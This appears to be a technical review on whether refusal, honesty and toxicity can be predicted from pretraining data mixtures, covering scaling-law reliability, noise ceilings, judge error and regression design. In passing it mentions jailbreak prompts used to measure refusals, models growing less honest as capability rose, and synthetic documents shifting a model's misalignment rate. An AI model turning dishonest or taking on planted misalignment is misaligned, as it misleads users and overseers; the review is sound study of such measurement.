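Accuracy may follow loss less often than good results on a dozen popular benchmarks suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), accuracy was close to linear in loss after a simple transformation. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend. An S-shaped curve could fit some of the sudden jumps, so a more flexible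 function might work on more than 39% of the tasks. But that curve would be hard to extrapolate from small models that are all still on its flat part.

A more worrying result for someone choosing a mixture is that the choice of validation text can change which dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the two groups scored about the same at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reversed which dataset looked better.

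This is probably because RedPajama includes a lot of code. Training on that code lowers a model's loss on programs without making the model any better at HellaSwag. When two models are trained on different data, their losses partly reflect how similar each one's data is to the validation text. In the forum question, adding forum text would clearly lower the loss measured on forum threads but not the loss measured on code, although the refusal rate would be the same whichever loss the developer measured.

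Whether loss tracks a benchmark score also depends on details of the evaluation. For ten tasks, Lourie and colleagues could compare two independent studies that used some of the same training data, and the trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A swarm would often have the same problem, because its models all have the same size and see the same number of tokens, so their losses differ much less than those of models that range from tiny to large.

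### Predictability under a fixed mixture

A more optimistic result came out in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture: 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They then predicted accuracy directly from the compute used in training, without going through loss:

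$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, $Q$ is rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, for example, ten times as much compute would raise $Q$ from 50% to about 65%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula on smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the benchmarks. Two-step fits, which first predicted a loss and then converted it into accuracy, were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points, even though they often matched the smaller runs better. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these larger errors to the second step amplifying errors from the first. A two-step fit for refusal would have the same weakness.

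This conflicts with the 39% result less than it may seem to, because the team chose twelve benchmarks, against 46 in the earlier analysis, and fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance. They also say the predictability depends on a fixed data mixture. When they trained another set of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well. But scores on code and mathematics, which the models couldn't learn from that data, stayed near chance at every compute budget, even though more compute lowered the loss on web pages.

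*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that, as long as the pretraining data stay the same, models with equal loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues suspect that research on the data itself needs different techniques.

In the forum question, the data are exactly what changes. Let $y$ be the refusal rate, $L$ the validation loss and $s$ the share of forum text, and suppose the developer has decided which other sources shrink. Then

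$$\frac{dy}{ds} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial L}\,\frac{dL}{ds} + \frac{\partial y}{\partial s}$$

The first term is the effect that passes through loss, and the second is the effect of forum text among models with the same loss. Experiments with a fixed mixture can estimate how refusal changes with loss, but they can't estimate the second term because $s$ never varies in them.

For example, suppose that changing the mixture to 15% forum text lowers the loss by 0.01, and that in fixed-mixture experiments a drop of that size accompanies a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the refusal rate. The two-step fit would predict the same rise here. But if people in forum threads seldom decline to answer, and the model learns to imitate them, the refusal rate could fall by five points at the same loss. Using the loss on each validation set instead of a single average would help somewhat, since two mixtures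 with the same average loss usually differ on some of the sets.

### Safety scores, capability and perplexity

Loss plausibly predicts some safety scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Capability improves as loss falls, so a good loss fit should help predict scores on those benchmarks.

However, loss probably tracks scores on those benchmarks because they largely test capability, as TruthfulQA does. On MASK, accuracy rose with training compute while honesty fell, so a developer who assumed that lower loss meant more honesty would have predicted the opposite of what happened, at least for those models. The correlations also come from models that differ widely in capability, while models in a swarm are much more alike.

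Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, provide a closer test because they changed the mixture while keeping the starting model fixed, although they mixed fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. Using two public collections of example conversations, Tulu 3 and Orca, they fine-tuned each model on four mixtures: the original proportions, equal numbers of tokens from each source, equal numbers of examples from each source, and proportions chosen by their method to minimise loss. The safety score averages ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, and TruthfulQA, so it measures neither refusal nor honesty in the MASK sense. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Lower perplexity and higher safety scores are better.

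| Mixture | Orca: perplexity | Orca: safety | Tulu 3: perplexity | Tulu 3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 1.668 | 51.1 | 2.127 | 47.4 |
| Equal tokens | 1.666 | 49.4 | 2.244 | 49.0 |
| Equal examples | 1.644 | 41.9 | 2.212 | 51.8 |
| Chosen to minimise loss | 1.643 | 44.3 | 2.080 | 52.7 |

On Orca, the two mixtures with the lowest perplexity had the two lowest safety scores. On Tulu 3, the mixture with the lowest perplexity had the best safety score, but the one with the second-lowest had the worst. For Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, two mixtures on Orca tied at a perplexity of 1.649 but scored 59.9 and 54.6 on safety.

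Each figure is a single score without an error bar, so some of these gaps might disappear if the team repeated the training. Lower perplexity sometimes went with better safety, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on Tulu 3. But using perplexity to choose the safest Orca mixture for the 70-billion-parameter model would have given a safety score about seven points lower than leaving the proportions unchanged. Li and colleagues think the Orca validation text was too different from the tests, and recommend choosing validation data that closely match the intended use.

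### Refusal within and between model families

Refusal has been harder to study this way because most published refusal rates come from post-trained assistants. Al Hasan and Biswas audited such models and found that refusal was more stable within model families than across them. On ToxiGen, three generations of small Llama models refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of harmless prompts, while three generations of small Qwen models refused 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3%. They conclude that post-training objectives shape these rates more than architecture or scale does.

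The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With three models per family, the difference between Llama and Qwen was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$ for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Refusals of harmless prompts also varied widely within the Llama family. On OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that look risky, they ranged from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 0.26% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is as low as the rates for most of the Qwen models. And a company that reuses its post-training methods probably also reuses much of its pretraining data, so consistency within a family can't show which of the two is responsible.

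Two of the audited models, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model and Qwen's own assistant, allow a better comparison because both were built on Qwen2.5-32B. On OR-Bench, the DeepSeek model gave harmful help on 15.69% of harmful prompts and the Qwen assistant on none, while both refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless prompts. Neither the pretraining mixture nor the pretraining loss can explain the difference in harmful compliance, which supports the view that post-training matters a great deal. A function from pretraining loss to behaviour, fitted to whichever assistants are available, would therefore mix up the effects of pretraining and post-training.

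### How averaging hides a change

Even if a change in the mixture strongly affects behaviour, it may barely affect the average loss. Suppose a new source improves the model's predictions on a fraction $f$ of the validation tokens by an average of $\delta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss then falls by

$$\Delta L = f\,\delta$$

If the loss on 1% of tokens falls by 1 nat (the unit of log probability with natural logarithms), the average loss falls by only 0.01. Ye and colleagues reported an average error of 0.008 when they predicted the loss on web text from the data mixture, so a developer could easily mistake the improvement for an error in the fit.

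For the affected tokens, though, 1 nat is a big change because it multiplies their probability by about 2.7. If one of them is the first word of a refusal, its probability might rise from 20% to 54%. A model that always picks the most likely word could then go from never refusing a particular request to always refusing it.

The assumption that 1% of the tokens are affected is also generous. Ordinary web text contains few passages in which an assistant turns down a request, and only the first words of such a passage determine whether it is a refusal. If the loss on one token in 10,000 falls by 1 nat, the average loss falls by 0.0001 nats. Replacing code with forum text might raise the loss on code by far more than that, so the overall loss could rise and hide the change in behaviour. This concern has some empirical support, since Tice and colleagues changed their models' misalignment rate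 with synthetic documents that made up only about 1% of the training data.

Measuring loss on different text can avoid this dilution. If the new source affects half of the tokens in a validation set, the same 1-nat improvement on those tokens lowers the average loss by 0.5 nats, which is easy to detect. The dilution argument is therefore a reason not to rely on loss on general web text, but it doesn't rule out using loss on a small set of well-chosen passages. Olmix did something similar for capabilities by measuring bits per byte on correct answers only.

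Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the average loss discards useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its accuracy early in training and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 individual validation tokens. The forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped fits to the average loss, even though the team gave those fits the true future loss. On eight of ten benchmarks, a version of the network given only the average token probability did worse than one given no token probabilities. These tasks all test capabilities, and no one seems to have tried the method on refusals.

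However, choosing the right passages may be difficult. In the Tulu 3 experiment, Li and colleagues had a separate validation set of safety conversations, which is roughly what the reply recommends. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the original proportions gave the lowest perplexity on that set (2.214) and the lowest safety score (47.4). The mixture with equal numbers of examples gave the highest perplexity (2.380) and a safety score of 51.8. The validation set and the tests were both about safety, but predicting the wording of safety conversations is a different task from judging toxic statements or avoiding common misconceptions.

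## Statistical theory: what noise and thresholds do to a fit

If loss can't serve as a proxy for refusal, the developer can still fit a function to measured refusal rates. But these rates are much noisier than losses, and they can stay near zero over a wide range of mixtures and then rise steeply. Both properties limit what the developer can learn from a fit, whichever regression method they use.

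In a hypothetical case, a developer follows the Olmix rule for five sources and trains 18 models, each on a different mixture, then tests each one on 200 harmful prompts. The average refusal rate is 30%. A mixture's true refusal rate is its average over infinitely many training runs and prompts, and these true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across mixtures. Models trained on the same mixture also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

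### Sources of variance

The measured refusal rate of model $i$ is a sum of four parts:

$$y_i = \mu + g_i + s_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate, $g_i$ is the effect of the mixture, $s_i$ is seed noise (random variation between training runs) and $e_i$ is the error in testing the finished model. A mixture fit can predict only $g_i$, because $s_i$ and $e_i$ would change if the developer repeated the training and testing.

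Some of the testing error comes from the choice of prompts, since another 200 would give a somewhat different rate. Some comes from decoding, the process that picks each word of an answer. Assistants usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. With one answer per prompt, the binomial standard error covers both:

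$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

This is 3.2 percentage points. If prompt $j$ has its own refusal probability $p_j$, the variance $p(1-p)$ is the sum of the variance of $p_j$ between prompts and the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is the decoding noise. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the decoding noise.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how often decoding changes a model's response to a harmful prompt. He gave 876 such prompts to four assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label (refusal, partial help or full compliance) at least once. Even when the model always took the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, probably because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware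 and inconsistency in the judge that labelled the responses.

The binomial formula overstates the noise when every model answers the same prompts. An unusually provocative set of 200 prompts raises every model's refusal rate by a similar amount, and the fit absorbs this into $\mu$. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of this from ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise them. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,165 questions, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with a binomial standard error of about 1.4. The calculations below keep the full 3.2 points, so they are somewhat pessimistic for a developer who reuses the same prompts.

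A fixed prompt wording likewise shifts every model, but may shift some more than others. If models with more forum text react more strongly to one phrasing of the instructions, the difference will appear in the fit as an effect of the mixture. Adding prompts with the same phrasing won't reduce this error, but averaging over several wordings, as Tice and colleagues did, will.

Seed noise enters at every stage of training because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two fine-tuning seeds of an 8-billion-parameter model and finds differences of up to 8 points in how often it refused harmless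 prompts. Both papers varied only the fine-tuning seed in these comparisons, so the figures don't include any noise from pretraining.

### The noise ceiling

If the parts are independent, their variances add up, and the highest $R^2$ that any function of the mixture can reach on new models is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{V_{\text{mix}}}{V_{\text{mix}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{test}}}$$

In the invented case, $V_{\text{mix}}$ is $5^2 = 25$, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is $4^2 = 16$ and $V_{\text{test}}$ is $3.24^2 = 10.5$, so the ceiling is 25/51.5, or about 0.49. A function that predicted every mixture's true refusal rate exactly would still leave about half of the variance unexplained, and its predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the measured rates. RegMix achieved rank correlations above 0.97 for loss.

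Using 2,000 prompts instead of 200 reduces $V_{\text{test}}$ to 1.05 but raises the ceiling only to about 0.59. Even with unlimited prompts, the ceiling would be 25/41, or 0.61, because the seed noise remains. The spread in true rates between mixtures affects the ceiling even more. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, the ceiling with 200 prompts would be 0.13, and a developer could easily conclude that the mixture had no effect.

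The $R^2$ on the models used for the fit can exceed this ceiling, because a regression also fits the noise. With five sources there are four independent shares, and a linear fit to 18 models would have an average $R^2$ of 4/17, or 0.24, even if the mixture had no effect. So a developer needs to test the fit on models left out of the regression, and compare the $R^2$ on those models with the ceiling instead of with 1.

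### Errors by the judge

Suppose that the judge labels 90% of real refusals as refusals and also labels 5% of compliant answers as refusals. If the true rate is $\theta$, the expected measured rate is

$$0.90\,\theta + 0.05\,(1-\theta) = 0.05 + 0.85\,\theta$$

The judge measures a true rate of 30% as 30.5%, so it looks almost perfect if the developer checks only the average. But it measures a true rise from 30% to 40% as a rise of 8.5 points. Every slope in the fit is multiplied by 0.85, which is Youden's $J$, the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus one. The spread between mixtures shrinks to 4.25 points and seed noise to 3.4, while the error from having 200 prompts stays about the same. The noise ceiling therefore falls from 0.49 to 0.45.

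Dividing the slopes by 0.85 removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides by $J$. However, the correction scales the noise along with the signal, so it leaves $R^2$ unchanged.

Real judges can be much less accurate than the invented one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in 150 small models, using prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the answers by hand and marked about 30% as compliant, while the judge had marked 55%. Most of the judge's errors were refusals that it labelled as compliance. Its error rates give a $J$ of roughly 0.6, so a slope fitted to its labels would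 be only about 60% of the true slope.

The problem is worse if the judge's accuracy depends on the mixture. Suppose forum text leaves the true refusal rate at 30% but makes refusals more casual, so that the judge catches 75% of them instead of 90%. The measured rate then drops from 30.5% to 26%, and the fit wrongly shows that forum text reduces refusal. A correction that assumes the same error rates for every model can't remove this error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a judge whose $J$ was 0.09 for one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 for another's. Using one correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. That judge graded correctness, but a judge of refusal could have the same problem. Chang and colleagues looked for differences in judge accuracy between pretraining corpora and found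 none, but they had only about 16 hand-labelled answers per corpus and don't take this as evidence that the judge treats all corpora alike.

### Choosing a regression for rates

A linear regression works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%, since a steep line can predict a negative rate. The exponential formula from the data mixing law has a floor but no upper limit, so it could predict refusal rates above 100%.

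A link function avoids this by transforming the rate before the fit. The usual choice is the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of source $j$, as in the data mixing law, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_j$ are fitted coefficients. Because the shares add up to one, the developer leaves one source out of the sum, and each $\beta_j$ describes the effect of replacing the omitted source with source $j$. A mixture change that raises the refusal rate from 30% to 35% adds 0.23 to the log-odds. The same addition raises a rate of 2% only to 2.5%. This seems more realistic than adding 5 points in both cases, since a model that almost never refuses is usually far from refusing most prompts.

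There are several ways to fit such a function, and they differ mainly in how they treat noise.

| Regression | Scale of the effects | Noise it allows for | Main weakness for refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Percentage points | The same amount for every model | Can predict impossible rates |
| Logistic | Log-odds | Prompts and decoding | Ignores seed noise |
| Overdispersed binomial | Log-odds | Prompts, decoding and seeds | Needs enough models to estimate the seed noise |
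| Beta | Usually log-odds | A general spread, estimated from the rates | Can't use rates of exactly 0% or 100% without adjusting them |

Ordinary logistic regression treats the 200 answers from each model as independent, although they all share the random variation of one training run. In the invented case, the real noise variance is 26.5 but logistic regression accounts for only 10.5, so its standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.6. With 2,000 prompts the factor rises to 4, because more prompts reduce the sampling noise but not the seed noise. A developer who used more prompts would therefore be more likely to report a chance difference as a real effect.

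An overdispersed binomial regression corrects this with one more parameter, $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

In the invented case $\rho$ is only about 0.008, but it multiplies the variance by 2.5 at 200 prompts. Beta regression also allows for extra spread, but in its basic form it ignores how many prompts lie behind each rate and cannot handle a rate of zero. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of refusing none of 200 prompts.

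An overdispersed binomial model is the best default for counts of refusals. If all the rates lie between about 20% and 80%, a linear fit will give nearly the same predictions and is easier to explain.

### How a smooth tendency becomes a step

A link function can't recover a trend that the measurements don't contain. Suppose now that forum text makes refusal more likely. For each prompt, take the log-odds margin, which is the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a compliant answer. Let its average over prompts be

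$$\bar m = -6 + 60\,x$$

where $x$ is the forum share, and let the margins of individual prompts have a normal distribution around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Under greedy decoding, where the model always gives the more likely response, it refuses whenever the margin is above zero. The refusal rate is then $\Phi(-6 + 60x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model instead picks between the two responses at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

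| Forum share | Average margin | Refusals, greedy | Refusals, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.0 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 2.5% | −4.5 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| 5% | −3.0 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 7.5% | −1.5 | 6.7% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 99.9% | 93% |

The average margin rises linearly with the share of forum text, but nearly all of the change in greedy refusals happens between 7.5% and 12.5%. If every model in the swarm has less than 5% forum text, a developer who tests 200 prompts with greedy decoding will see almost no refusals. A linear fit to those results is flat at zero, so it predicts no refusals at 15%, where the true rate is 99.9%. A logistic fit has roughly the right shape, but the data can't determine where the curve should rise, because many logistic curves are equally close to zero below 5%. Even with 2,000 prompts, the developer would expect fewer than three refusals at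 5% forum text.

Random decoding makes the trend visible at smaller shares. At a share of 5%, the developer would expect about 14 refusals in 200 prompts, compared with at most one with no forum text. Unusually, adding noise to each answer makes the measurement more informative here. Measuring the margins directly would be better still, because their average is linear in the share and 200 prompts are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07.

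*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general definition of this situation, in which a yes-or-no benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the idea well known in 2023 by arguing that many of the "emergent abilities" of larger models were products of the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a pass-or-fail score can jump even when the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly with model size, and their finding that most of the jumps they re-plotted on continuous metrics became smooth. Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real. Their argument was about model size, but the same mathematics applies to a data source's share of the pretraining data.

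The argument doesn't cover every jump. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), both performance on the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval and the probability assigned to the correct answer started to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the cases where changing the metric didn't remove the jump. Learning itself can likewise have a threshold in data share, and then the margin would jump too.

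*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to add numbers, the results from different seeds fell into two clusters, one better than the other, even on a continuous metric. If refusal behaved like this, an average refusal rate of 30% could come from some runs near 10% and others near 50%. With one run per mixture, the developer might then mistake a difference between clusters for an effect of the mixture.

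Calling such a step an artefact is only partly right, because a user whose request is refused gets no help whether the margin was 0.1 or 5. The continuous measure is easier to predict, but the developer still has to convert the prediction into a refusal rate, and near the step a small error in the margin becomes a large error in the rate. For example, at a forum share of 10%, where the true greedy refusal rate is 50%, overestimating the average margin by 0.5 would give a predicted rate of 69%.

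### Measured noise

Most measurements of seed noise concern capabilities. Madaan and colleagues measured it on 13 benchmarks and found standard deviations from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. On all ten benchmarks where they could compare a pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, the continuous score had less noise relative to its average. Continuous scores are therefore promising substitutes, but a low-noise score is useful only if it also differs between mixtures.

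In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. Using models trained on 25 corpora, they checked how often small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked a pair of corpora in the same order as models with one billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this "decision accuracy" had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of signal to noise, but only a weak correlation with signal or noise alone.

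This ratio can mislead because the largest of many differences can be large by chance. If 25 models had identical true scores and normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest measured scores would still average about 3.9 standard deviations of the noise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.2, and models with 150 million parameters ordered the pairs of corpora correctly 46% of the time, no better than chance.

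Developers can estimate noise from a model's checkpoints without extra training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models to test this shortcut, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). But their 30 benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or code. To use the shortcut for an assistant's refusals, a developer would have to post-train several checkpoints of each model, and nobody seems to have checked whether the relationship holds for refusals.

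van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which are plausible sizes for proxy models. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but two of the ten largest models were outliers whose loss had spiked during training. A couple of runs like that could badly distort a fit to 18 models. The nearest thing to a behavioural outcome in the study is gender bias, such as how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence. The bias scores varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues put down to unreliable tests, not to real differences in bias. For a mixture fit the cause hardly matters, because noise from a bad test lowers the ceiling just as much.

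Chang and colleagues studied refusal itself. They took openly available one-billion-parameter models, trained on 25 corpora with three pretraining seeds each, and gave each model the same safety post-training with two different seeds. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in refusal rate across the resulting 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. With one model per corpus, the noise ceiling would therefore be about 0.49, which happens to match the invented case. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the corpus share runs from 12% to 70%.

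A single model's refusal rate typically differed from its corpus average by 3.44 percentage points, while the corpus averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, 23% of comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages. With three pretraining runs per corpus, the typical error fell to 1.99 points, which would raise the ceiling to about 0.74. The corpora differ in filtering and deduplication as well as sources, and the team fitted no function to their proportions, so this isn't a mixture fit. The results do show that pretraining data can affect refusal after identical post-training, and that the effect is about as large as the noise.

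Giving every model in the swarm the same seed doesn't seem to make the seed's chance effects cancel out in comparisons. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data order and initial parameters, but tiny differences in the order of the hardware's calculations still produced different models. The reruns matched the original in which prompts they refused only slightly better than models trained with other seeds did.

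### Dividing a fixed budget

The developer can spend a budget on more mixtures, more seeds per mixture or more prompts per model. For prompts, the best number depends on what they cost relative to training. If training a model costs $C$ and testing it on one prompt costs $c$, the number of prompts per model that gives the most precise slopes for the money is

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{V_{\text{seed}}}\cdot\frac{C}{c}}$$

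with $V_{\text{seed}}$ expressed as a squared proportion (0.0016 in the invented case). If one training run costs as much as testing 10,000 prompts, the best number is about 1,150. Compared with 200 prompts per model, this reduces the variance of the slopes by about a quarter for the same total cost. Going up to 2,000 would be almost as good, so the exact number isn't critical.

In practice, testing can take even less compute. Chang and colleagues report about 745 processor-hours to pretrain one of their models, 30 to post-train it, and fewer than two to generate and judge 20 answers to each of 6,226 prompts. The developer should therefore use every good prompt available, and will probably run out of distinct prompts before running out of budget.

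The same reasoning applies to post-training. Given the variance shares and costs that Chang and colleagues report, post-training each base model three or four times with different seeds would be most efficient. This reduces the noise variance by about a fifth compared with post-training each model once for the same money. Pretraining is a smaller part of the cost for smaller proxy models, so fewer repeats would make sense for them.

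It is less obvious how to divide the pretraining runs between mixtures and seeds. In a linear fit with one source varying against a fixed block of the others, the standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}\,\mathrm{SD}(x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the total noise per model, $N$ is the number of models and $\mathrm{SD}(x)$ is the spread of the shares. The formula contains only the total number of models, so 18 mixtures with one run each give the same precision as six mixtures with three runs each, if the shares are equally spread out. But the Olmix formula has six coefficients for five sources, so six mixtures would leave no way to check its shape. New mixtures are therefore the better use of most runs.

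The developer still needs a few repeats to estimate the noise ceiling and to tell a poor fit from a noisy outcome. With 18 runs, the developer could reasonably train 13 mixtures once each and a central mixture five times. Five runs determine the size of the seed noise only to within about 35%, but that is enough to tell whether the ceiling is nearer 0.2 or 0.8.

A developer who only wants to answer the forum question can compare models at two forum shares instead of training a swarm. With 2,000 prompts per model, the difference between one model at 5% forum text and one at 15% would have a standard error of 5.8 points, too large to detect an effect of 5 points. Training six models at each share would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. This comparison assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show what would happen at 10%, or if a different source shrank.

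Varying the shares more widely is often the least compute-intensive way to improve the fit. Doubling their spread halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many models. A wide range also makes it less likely that the whole swarm lies on the flat side of a step. RegMix's mixtures, centred on the natural sizes of the sources, worked well for predicting loss. For refusal, a better design would start with a few widely spaced forum shares, perhaps from 0% to 30%, and then put most of the remaining runs where the refusal rate is changing.

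## Experiments that vary a data share in several steps

Nobody appears to have published a swarm regression that predicts refusal, honesty, toxicity or self-description from mixture proportions. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers raise the share of one kind of text in several steps and measure an outcome at each step. These experiments are rare, since most controlled pretraining studies compare a single share with none. In three of them, researchers trained models from scratch and measured toxic language, recall of facts, and the choice between two answers in an artificial language. Only the recall experiment came with a fitted law for how much data a model needs, but the published toxicity scores are detailed enough to fit curves to.

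### 4chan posts from 0% to 25%

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed C4's filtered web pages with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They trained models with the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two models at each share that differed only in their random seed. Each of the 12 runs took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, so the total was at most about 2,300 GPU hours, roughly a ninth of what Tice and colleagues used for one of their models.

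The team kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts on top, so the training set grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. This avoids the replacement problem, because no other source shrinks in absolute terms, but the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. Going by these totals, 4chan posts made up about 22% of the largest training set, which is labelled 25%, so the labels may not be exact mixture proportions.

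To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to elicit toxic continuations. An automatic rater, the Perspective API, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The toxicity of the base models rose with the 4chan share up to 20%. As the share went from 0 to 10%, their score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

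The pattern changed when the team tried to remove the toxicity. They first used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model writes. Among the steered models, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then climbed again, but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan posts. Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score only from 41.4 to 36.3 for the model trained without 4chan posts, but from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model with a 10% share. Strong steering lowered the latter model's score to 2.6, but its loss on ordinary web text was much higher (3.23, up from 2.62).

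Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes steering along it imprecise. More toxic text would reduce this overlap. This would explain the improvement up to 10% but not the deterioration after it. Perhaps, beyond 10%, the model's toxicity grows faster than the ability of steering to remove it, but the experiments don't test this.

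Post-training with more ordinary methods produced a similar curve. The table gives toxicity scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), for data shares up to 20%.

| 4chan share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
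| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Raising the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 10% increased the base model's ToxiGen score by 8.1 points but lowered the score after DPO by 11.4. After SFT alone, the same increase lowered the score by only 1.7 points. A function fitted to base models would therefore have predicted the wrong sign for the effect on the finished assistant. The coefficient for forum text in a mixture fit depends on the post-training recipe as well as the text, so a developer can't apply it to another recipe without checking.

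The drop of more than 16 points after DPO on RealToxicityPrompts is too large to plausibly be seed noise, but the SFT scores on ToxiGen span only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The rise between 15% and 20% appears in all four columns, but the columns share the same base models, so an unlucky pair of pretraining runs at 20% would have affected all four.

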